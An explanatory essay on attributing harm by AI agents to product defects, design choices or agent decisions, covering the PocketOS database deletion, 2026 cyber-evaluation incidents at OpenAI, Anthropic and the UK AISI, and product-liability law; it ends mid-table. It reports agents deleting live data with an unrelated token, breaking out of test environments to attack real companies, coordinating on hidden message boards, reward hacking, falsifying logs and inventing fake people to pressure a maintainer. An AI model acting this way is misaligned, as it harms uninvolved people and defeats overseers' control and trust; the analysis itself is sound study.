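# Defect, design choice or decision: how to classify harmful actions by AI agents

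## What is being classified, and the three categories

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Businesses use agents to write software, manage servers and handle customers' requests. Agents act on real systems, so they can do damage. They have deleted databases and personal files, and during tests in 2026 some intruded on computers outside the test. An incident is an event in which an agent's action causes harm or breaches a limit that someone set for it. Attribution means saying what the incident is due to.

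People attribute incidents to three main causes: a fault in a product, choices by the people who built or deployed the agent, and a decision by the agent itself. They often mix these without noticing. The Tom's Hardware headline *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* calls the AI rogue and the deletion accidental. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes one deletion as both a mistake and an "autonomous decision".

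### Where an agent's action comes from

The model is only one part of an AI agent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts four layers (model, harness, tools and environment) and warns that a well-trained model can still go wrong because of a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. A slightly different division is more useful for attribution. It groups tools with environment, because both determine what the agent can reach, and treats safeguards as a separate layer, because they can fail on their own.

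The trained model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software that reads some of that output as orders to tools. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes it as the scaffolding that turns a model into a working agent by giving the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), running the loop of steps, passing orders to tools and feeding back the results. Permissions and environment are the passwords, files, accounts and machines the agent can reach. The same agent has different data and stakes on a company laptop than on someone's phone. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and approval steps that act on the model from outside.

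A harmful action happens only if the model writes an order, the harness forwards it, some permission makes it valid, and no safeguard stops it. The layers also affect one another. For example, an agent wiped a developer's home directory in August 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* raises the possibility that an automatic safety measure contributed by switching the work to a different model partway through.

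Programmers write the harness, the permission system and many of the safeguards line by line, but a model's behaviour comes from training. Developers choose the training data and a training procedure, which adjusts the very large set of numbers that make up the model until its outputs score well. An investigator can search a harness for the line that forwarded an order, but the model contains no line such as "if the password fails, delete the storage". Anthropic repeats a remark by its co-founder Chris Olah that such systems are "grown more than they are built", meaning that researchers set the conditions and cannot always predict the result.

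Even after an incident, the developer may be unable to identify the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's tentative explanation was that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have led to the flattery.

### The PocketOS deletion

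PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud host, stored the data. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

Crane gave this account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X that millions of people saw. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a test copy of the service, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It looked for another way in and found a token, which software uses like a password, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage internet domain names and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway that held the live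 production database and its backups. It all took nine seconds. That Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars.

Crane wrote the post mistakenly believing that three months of data had been permanently lost. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports for ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Railway keeps a separate set of backups for disasters.

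Four organisations controlled parts of what happened:

| Layer | At PocketOS | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Harness | Cursor's coding agent, with Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules | Cursor and PocketOS |
| Permissions and environment | A stored token with full access to the account; live data and ordinary backups on one volume | PocketOS and Railway |
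| Safeguards | Cursor's advertised guardrails; Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, which did not cover the route the agent used | Cursor and Railway |

### Defect, design choice, decision

A product has a defect when it differs from what its maker intended, or is less safe than people are entitled to expect, no matter how careful the maker was. Someone who calls an incident a defect is saying what departed from the plan.

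At PocketOS the answer depends on whose plan one means. Railway's API behaved as it always had, and as Railway intended. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the host's own account of the event, Abdelwahab explains that the request carried a valid token and that the system honoured it as it would a request from any script. But the API fell well short of expected safety. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, and had no obvious reason to think that a deletion requested by software would take effect at once. Cooper's first reply to Crane was that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

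The agent's own conduct is a better candidate for a departure from the plan, though even here the wording matters. Cursor's standing instructions, as the agent later quoted them to Crane, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that keeps track of versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The action fell outside the letter of the rule while plainly defeating its purpose. Cursor also advertised guardrails against tool calls that could destroy production environments, and the deletion went through regardless. (Courts have tests of their own for which expectations count.)

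A design choice is something that the developer (the organisation that trains the model) or the deployer (the one that puts it to work) settled, knowingly or by omission, and could reasonably have settled otherwise. The same goes for the makers of the harness and the host. The PocketOS case involved many such choices. Railway could have applied its delay to every route, and did so within days. It could also have stored ordinary backups separately from the data they copied. Cursor could have required human approval that the agent could not supply itself. Crane could have kept the token off the machine, or kept a recent copy of the data elsewhere. Many online commenters blamed Crane alone. *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* (Baba Aissa, 2026) quotes in its headline the verdict that it was entirely "this guy's" fault.

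People can disagree about whether an alternative was available. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access and reports that this token had the broadest. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right level obvious and made the broadest the easiest to end up with. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit access to one workspace or one project, while Crane wanted a token limited to one kind of operation, managing domain names. Only the level meant for outside applications offers permissions that specific. So PocketOS could have limited the token's reach, but perhaps not in the way its founder would have thought of.

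A decision is an action that can be explained by what the agent represented as true, what it was pursuing and which options it weighed. Calling an action a decision does not imply that the agent is conscious or guilty. The PocketOS deletion can be explained this way fairly naturally. The agent was trying to clear the credential problem, and it represented the volume as belonging only to staging, so it represented the deletion as harmless to live data. It could have asked Crane or looked for a non-destructive fix, but it did neither. On this account, the deletion was a sensible step given a false premise, and an agent with the right premise would probably have acted differently.

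The evidence for that premise is thin, however. It comes from the agent's reply when Crane asked it afterward why it had deleted the volume, which Crane called a confession. A model will produce a fluent explanation on request whether or not the explanation matches what produced the action, and this one was written to an angry customer. It isn't a record of what went on during the nine seconds, though it fits the facts of the case, which gives the premise some support.

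All three descriptions can be true of the same event, and people who know the details switch freely between them. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated", and in the next sentence calls it a next-word predictor doing what such machines do. He then proposes only changes to Railway's design as remedies.

### Dennett's three stances

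The philosopher Daniel Dennett described this sort of switching half a century earlier. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how one might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer and found three strategies, which he called stances.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopeless for chess moves, because there are too many variables, but it is the right stance for breakdowns, such as a computer that does not answer because nobody has plugged it in. Someone taking the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that each part will perform its function. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction holds only while the clock works as designed,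 so predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires the physical stance.

The intentional stance also assumes that the system is rational. Someone taking this stance attributes certain information and goals to the system, works out the most reasonable action given both, and predicts that the system will take it. Dennett thought this was already the best way to play against the strongest chess programs of 1971, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning the system takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. One person can switch among the three without contradiction.

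In 1971 Dennett wrote that we can treat a computer as an intentional system without claiming that it really has beliefs. He argued that the predictions are the same whether we say it has beliefs or "information complexes". By 1981 he claimed more, that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Calling an agent's action a decision, in the sense defined above, requires only the weaker claim from 1971.

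Dennett also observed that when a person defies our predictions, we first suppose that they lacked some information or wanted something unexpected, and only later doubt their rationality as a whole. He added in 1981 that false beliefs need a history, which consists mostly of true beliefs. Applied to PocketOS, this favours the mistaken premise over a more sinister explanation. The agent really was working in staging, and could have assumed from this that the volume belonged to staging.

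The stances match the three categories only roughly. Decision fits the intentional stance well. Defect and the physical stance both concern malfunction, but nothing physical broke at PocketOS. The design stance is about how a system works, whereas design choice is about what people could have done instead. The design stance also assumes that somebody knows what the parts are for. That holds for a harness, but no engineer assigned functions to the parts of a trained model, so the stance soon stops being useful there. Investigators then talk about goals and beliefs, partly because they have nothing better.

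### Explanation, responsibility and remedy

After an incident, people need to explain why it happened, decide who should be held responsible, and choose what to change. They often do one of these and think they have done another.

Explaining a harmful action by the agent's goals does not make the agent blameworthy, and it does not excuse anyone else. Dennett held that one can take the intentional stance toward a machine whether or not it is conscious or a moral agent. A guard dog that bites a visitor has, in this thin sense, decided to bite, but the visitor will still expect the owner to pay for the injury.

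Responsibility depends on rules about who owes what to whom, and different rules can give different answers for the same conduct. In *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion piece on the US Federal Trade Commission, Zweifel-Keegan argues that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking law may not reach so far. The agent's workings are the same in both cases. Crane partly kept the jobs separate, blaming Cursor and Railway in his post and leaving the question of the model's share to a later one.

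People easily mistake a remedy for an admission of fault. When Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used, Tom's Hardware wrote that the company appeared "to admit some culpability". The change may have been an admission, but Railway had a reason to make it even if the fault lay wholly with Cursor or Crane, because Railway controlled the point at which a delay would protect every customer. Cooper said that improvements of this kind were already in development before the deletion.

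Ezell and colleagues designed their method for investigating incidents to help find fixes. They sort causes into system factors (such as training and the harness), contextual factors (such as the task and the tools) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). Some causes fit more than one category. For example, a badly specified reward (the score that training pushes a model to raise) belongs to the system but also encodes the task. They advise filing such a cause wherever it best helps to find a fix. That works for an engineer, but not for a court deciding who pays for three months of missing reservations, because moving a cause to another category may change which company pays.

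## The 2026 testing incidents and how their owners explained them

Crane had little more than the agent's own answer to explain why it had deleted his data. Three episodes that became public in July and August 2026 were much better documented, because the organisations running the agents kept transcripts of what each agent did, including its reasoning trace, the text a model writes for itself before and between its actions. Even with these records, Anthropic withdrew part of its first explanation within six weeks.

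All three episodes took place during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems. The agent typically has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a target. Testers commonly switch off the safeguards that would block hacking in a public product, to see the most the model can do. An agent that attacks a computer in such a test is doing what the testers asked, but in these cases the agents went on to attack companies and people who had nothing to do with the test.

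The official explanations depend on the meaning of "alignment". A model is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its developer or user intended and keeps to the limits they set. Misalignment is a tendency to pursue something else.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Fortune (2026) reported that two models had escaped from a locked-down test environment. OpenAI published a much fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August.

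The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. Some ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and others on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

The trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving messages for one another on an internal server and found ways to reach the internet. One OpenAI team saw some of this late that month. On 4 July the agents' activity took the server down. The security staff who rebuilt it also erased the messages, but the leaders of the response did not know a message board existed. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

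By 8 July the agents had a new message board. From 11 to 13 July they carried out a large attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of the company's servers and taking a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, a day after an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network.

Three outside researchers measured the scale of the episode, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95% of those involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of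 agents on these tasks, so most never took part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

OpenAI describes much of this as reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the task's authors did not intend. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They already had a way to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

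OpenAI blamed both the models' misalignment and its own failures in safeguards and response. It lists four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It concedes that it had not extended the protections of its public products to all internal evaluations, and it faults its own handling of the early warning signs. In a technical report issued the same day, OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the evaluations, which is closer to describing a defect.

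### The limits of the outside inquiry

METR and Redwood's report is the only independent check on OpenAI's account from that summer, and OpenAI limited its scope. METR had to stay within the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI requested the question about whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed.

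The terms of METR's inquiry excluded the agents' messages during training in May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own network after 13 July. They also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how effective the safeguards were, and whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. As a result, the inquiry supports OpenAI's explanation much better on the agents' conduct than on the safeguards. METR saw for itself that agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. It thought the disabled filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but testing this was outside the inquiry's terms.

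The evidence had weaknesses. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and worked with about 1,300 transcripts. Most were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught these agents making mistakes, and it noticed no lies but could not rule them out. The researchers could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the falsifications that METR found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful one would have been harder to find.

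OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. METR says that, apart from removals marked in the text, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. One marked removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which is important for attributing the incident. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

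### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, had found three incidents by 24 July and published them on 30 July. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems.

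In all six runs, Claude was attempting a test built by an outside firm, Irregular. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it could reach the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same real company, whose website shared its name with the test's fictional target. The agent attacked the company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

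In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code. It went to great lengths to do so, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number it needed to register. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

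In the remaining run, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but added that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. It reasoned that the models had attacked because that was their task, and had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise because the prompt was misleading. It saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. Anthropic also listed precautions that it and Irregular had missed, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live.

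By the earlier definitions, the open connection was a defect in the test environment, since nobody had intended it, and the missing checks were design choices made by omission. Classifying the models' actions is less certain because it depends on what they believed. A false belief about the internet cannot explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company. Anthropic said the model assumed the company was part of the challenge. It also thought Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. However, it expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model was the one that stopped.

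### The tests at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

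Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. To get the code approved, the agent invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

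AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not instructed them to leave outsiders alone. Nobody had told them that they were offline, so the excuse Anthropic had offered for its models a few days before does not apply. In a number of runs, however, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks this contributed but cannot be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

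AISI first attributed the behaviour to both the agent's aims and AISI's own decisions. It wrote that the agent "fundamentally" acted as it did to complete the task, and that the deception was a by-product. It also accepted that its evaluation design had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been slow to reconsider. AISI could not yet tell when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

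Anthropic's first response focused on testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a company statement calling for a broader conversation about "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents".

### What Anthropic reclassified

On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing both sets of incidents in depth. On 9 September, it published its findings on its own incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

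The main change was to Anthropic's account of what the models had believed. In July, Anthropic had written that Claude attacked real systems because Claude believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the models' conduct to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

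The new labels fit the three incidents to different degrees. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had strong evidence that it was on the real internet and explained it away. Anthropic called Opus 4.7 reckless because it knew its target was real and almost never asked whether it had permission to attack. The research model had at least tested whether its surroundings were real, though it misread the results. But its decision to stop, the main reason for optimism in July, now looked like luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic ran it again from points in the same transcript.

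The investigators reached these conclusions by reading the reasoning traces more closely, pausing transcripts to question the model, examining its internal activity and running replays, which put a model back into a reconstructed incident with one condition changed. In replays with Mythos 5, they made it more obvious that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the investigators inserted text stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. This result is the strongest evidence against the July account, because if a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

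Replays also have problems. The investigators restarted the model partway through, so some of its misconduct may have been a continuation of what it had already done. Other AI models simulated the surroundings and graded many of the results. Anthropic trusts traces and follow-up answers more, which researchers have more practice interpreting. However, those methods rely on the model to report its reasons honestly, and in July Anthropic had been too ready to assume that it did.

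Anthropic kept much of its July account. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. It regards the misconduct as a more severe form of problems it had already reported in its models, not a new kind of misalignment. It did not find that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware that it was reasoning misleadingly, and it could not identify a single root cause in training. But Anthropic now attributes the incidents to failures in both the models and the test setup, and no longer claims that the setup explains most of what happened.

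It also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The July search had missed the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. It had not yet studied the fourth incident as closely as the other three, and had arranged for METR to review all four.

### The October assessments of the AISI incident

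On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic both published alignment investigations of the AISI incident. AISI (2026) kept its August explanation, describing alignment failure as "an additional dimension" of the episode and still insisting that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed findings. The researchers took a summary of the run up to the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered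 that attacking would harm a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion that its approach was acceptable. This is close to what Anthropic had called biased reasoning six weeks earlier. The agreement carries some weight because AISI examined a different incident, which was not complicated by a false statement about internet access. However, the two organisations shared and discussed their findings, so their conclusions were not wholly independent. AISI was also giving METR access to the transcripts for a separate review.

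Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs, out of 43 with Mythos 5, in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's language was considerably harsher than it had been in August. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That phrase describes how the agent treated the maintainer, but not whether it believed the maintainer was a real person. In the original run, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

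The table gives the first and later labels for each event. Anthropic and AISI have separate rows for the AISI incident because they initially explained it differently.

| Event | First label | Later label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Escape from a locked-down test environment (21 July disclosure, as reported by Fortune) | Misalignment, together with safeguards not extended to all internal evaluations (OpenAI, 26 August) |
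| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Closer to a harness and operational failure (Anthropic, 30 July) | Recklessness (Anthropic, 9 September) |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | The same, with conduct "short of ideal" | Biased reasoning and recklessness; the most serious of the cases |
| Anthropic's research model breaks into a company's application | The same, with credit for stopping | Biased reasoning; the stop may have been luck |
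| Mythos 5 targets a maintainer in AISI's tests: AISI's view | Persistence on a hard and sometimes misconfigured task, enabled partly by AISI's own design choices (AISI, 4 August) | The same, with alignment failure and "motivated reasoning" added (Järviniemi and colleagues, 23 October) |
| The same event: Anthropic's view | A reason to discuss how to test agents safely (Axios, 4 August) | "A severe form of dishonesty" (quoted by Bot Mutiny, 23 October) |

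## The case for treating the failure as a product defect

Anthropic and AISI could study Mythos 5's transcripts and rerun the model to establish what it had believed, but an ordinary victim cannot. Supporters of the defect view think an injured person should have to show only that the product was less safe than it ought to have been and that this caused the harm, not what happened inside the model or the company that made it.

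Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, compared AI with ordinary goods in a debate on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes her: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Van Sparrentak wants AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the AI Act sets duties for companies and gives victims no right to compensation, so it does not replace a liability law.

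### What a victim would otherwise have to prove

Without product liability, an injured person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) discusses a difficulty that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has raised. If a developer skipped a safety test, the victim must still show that the test would have led the developer to change the model or hold it back, which is hard when nobody can trace the harm through the model's inner workings. Weil proposes strict liability (paying for harm regardless of the care taken) for abnormally dangerous activities, whether or not there was a defect, but the difficulty he raises also supports treating the failure as a product defect. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about self-driving cars, similarly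 feared that trials over fault would turn into costly disputes about "esoteric, alleged engineering failures".

Ramakrishnan thinks these worries are overblown. Courts decide whether a person was careless without knowing how that person's brain works, and they can judge a developer by its policies, release decisions and accident rates. American judges have often relaxed the ordinary rules of proof when those rules would have shut out a whole class of plausible claims, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos. This answer is fair in principle, but it helps a particular victim only if the judge in their case also agrees to relax the rules.

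Another argument for the defect view is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian (2025) describe this argument in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* and associate it with Abraham and Rabin, Miriam Buiten and Catherine Sharkey. Users often cannot tell whether an agent has a defect, and could not alter the agent even if they knew. At PocketOS, the argument is strong for the agent's readiness to delete things, which Crane could not have changed, but weaker for the token, which he could have kept off the machine.

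### The American tests

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Courts often draw on the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) recognises defects in manufacturing, in design, and in instructions or warnings. CALI's law textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reproduces its main provisions. Under section 2(a), a product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised", so liability is strict. For a design defect, the victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available, so the court has to consider the maker's choices.

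Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) helps a victim who cannot say what went wrong. It covers circumstantial evidence of a defect, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998). A jury may infer a defect from the accident itself if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and other causes are not the sole explanation. The official commentary gives the example of a new aircraft whose wings fall off in normal flight. The victim need not prove whether the aircraft was badly assembled or badly designed.

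The section 3 inference is probably the defect view's best tool in American law, because it does not require anyone to explain the model. A victim could argue that an agent doing routine work in a test copy of a service does not ordinarily wipe the live database unless something is wrong with the product. The maker would point to the misplaced token and the host's missing delay. Both contributed to the PocketOS deletion, but they can hardly be the sole explanation when the agent went looking for the token. The New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions similarly treat some design defects as akin to manufacturing defects proved by circumstantial evidence. For those products, the jury does not weigh risks against benefits as it usually would.

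Under the older consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Clune (2024) recounts in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that this was once the main test for design defects, under the second Restatement. The third Restatement rejected it, and about half the states have dropped or restricted it in favour of weighing risk against utility. Critics call it vague and easy for juries to misuse, while many supporters see it as the test that best serves injured people.

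American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which Ramakrishnan describes as the first major injury suit over this kind of chatbot, a federal trial court held that the chatbot was a product. A Missouri appeals court has held that a ride-hailing app is also a product, but a California trial court refused to treat social media platforms as products. An essay in Lawfare argues that courts should look to the principles behind product liability rather than to whether the thing is tangible. Software resembles both a product and a service, however, and Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, which favours negligence rules.

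Legislators could settle whether AI models are products. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has published a model state bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), which would declare the most advanced models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. California's AB 316 is narrower. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence, as *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains. Yao would apply strict product liability when an agent changes its own intermediate goals, or takes an unvetted step, without checking with the user. Courts would use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from its task. Yao thinks examining the model's internals would not help them.

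### Whether a model can have a manufacturing defect

Section 2(a) would be the easiest rule for a victim to use, because care is no defence and the victim doesn't have to propose a better design. But it fits factory goods better than AI models. An inspector can compare a cracked bottle with sound ones from the same plant, whereas every copy of a given AI model has the same weights, the numbers that training produced. If one copy tends to use passwords it was not given, all the others do too.

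Ramakrishnan doubts that a model's misbehaviour can count as a manufacturing defect, since courts generally understand such defects as flaws in a particular item, not in a whole product line. Gabison and Xian draw a similar line between a flaw in one unit or batch and a flaw in all of them. One could try to defend the analogy with manufacturing defects in three ways.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are published documents that describe how each company's models should behave. If such a document is the intended design, then a model that violates it departs from that design, even though every copy of the model does the same. The wording of section 2(a) does not require a comparison with a non-defective copy.

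However, checking an agent against a behavioural specification is harder than checking a product against a blueprint. A blueprint specifies how to build something, whereas a behavioural specification describes the conduct the developer hopes for, and much of it calls for judgement. An agent told both to finish its work and to avoid irreversible harm may break one instruction by following the other. Even a short, concrete rule can leave room for argument, as Cursor's ban on destructive git commands did at PocketOS.

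The law professor Mark Geistfeld, who is the reporter (lead drafter) for the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, has a deeper objection. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) contrasts AI safety measures with an airbag. The maker intends the airbag to inflate when certain physical triggers occur, so if it does and a passenger is still hurt, it has not departed from its design. Developers typically write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash". The intended design is then the safe outcome itself, so every harm the measure was meant to prevent counts as a departure, no matter how careful the developer was and even if the failure was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

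A defender of the blueprint argument could answer that strict liability always works this way, since even a careful bottler pays when a bottle explodes. But the bottler's blueprint describes only the bottle, so the rule does not cover some accidents with sound bottles. If a specification requires safe outcomes, the rule covers every unsafe one. Geistfeld's objection seems right for the broad goals in these documents. It is weaker against narrow commitments, such as a guarantee that the agent will never run a deletion without a person's approval, because an engineer can build and check that safeguard much like an airbag.

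**The training run as the factory.** On this version, the developer designs a training procedure, and the run that carries it out is the manufacturing. If the run goes wrong, every copy of the model has the same defect. This fits a real accident in training, such as a corrupted data file. It fits less well when the procedure ran exactly as planned but produced a model that nobody wanted, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. Ramakrishnan observes that developers discover a model's weights rather than design them. That makes "design" an awkward word for the result, but there is still no blueprint of the correct weights to check the actual ones against.

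An agent's rare harmful action can be compared to a single defective unit of a product. A user whose agent suddenly does something terrible after months of good service may feel like the buyer of the one cracked bottle. For example, the agent might take a harmful action once in every 10,000 tasks on average, with the same chance each time.

| Tasks | Expected harmful actions | Chance of at least one |
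|---|---|---|
| 100 (one user) | 0.01 | 1% |
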